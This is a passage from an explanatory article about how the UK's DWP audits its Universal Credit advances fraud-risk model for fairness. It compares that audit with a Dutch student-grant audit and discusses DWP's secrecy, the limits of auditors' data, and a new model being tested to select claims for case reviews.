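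DWP's analysts had the score and the staff decision for every referral, so they could measure precision by group. The Dutch auditors had outcomes for very few students, but they had the full formula and reliable totals on migration background. Outsiders checking DWP's work have neither set of information. DWP withheld 17 answers from its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under the law-enforcement exemption, including how often it uses the model and what data it trained the model on. It is reasonable to keep the warning signs secret, since fraudsters would otherwise avoid them. It is harder to see how they could exploit the model's version number, which DWP also withheld. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

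The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP and examined classified information. IMA (2026) was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. DUO could have given the same assurance about its profile. To rule out the problem DUO had, the authority would also need to know whether the model's other inputs act as proxies for nationality, and the referral ratio of 2.27 suggests that some may.

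Giving auditors anonymised records might not help much. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, and found that common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could make the measured gaps between groups unreliable. The Dutch method avoids this problem because the statistics office works with the full records and releases only totals. DWP could ask Britain's Office for National Statistics, which holds census answers on ethnicity, to try something similar.

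The audits also differed in who judged the results. An outside firm reviewed DUO's checks, a minister answered to parliament for them, and a court decided how DUO could use its evidence. DWP chose the fairness test, ran it and decided that its own model had passed. MPs and campaigners could make DWP publish the figures, but nobody outside the department has yet made it act on them.

### Testing a model for claim reviews

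In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and at what rates for each protected group. DWP gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). That may be literally accurate, because the advances model sends requests to staff for review, but DWP did not mention this model, the only one for which it had already published comparisons.

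A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already receiving Universal Credit get the right amount. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The new model needs a different fairness test from the advances model because being selected for review sometimes helps the claimant. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that DWP is paying someone too little. If the model selects disabled claimants more often, for example, DWP would have to count the underpayments it corrects for them as well as the money it takes back. It would also need to know which claimants are disabled, and for the advances model it did not have enough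 answers about disability to tell.
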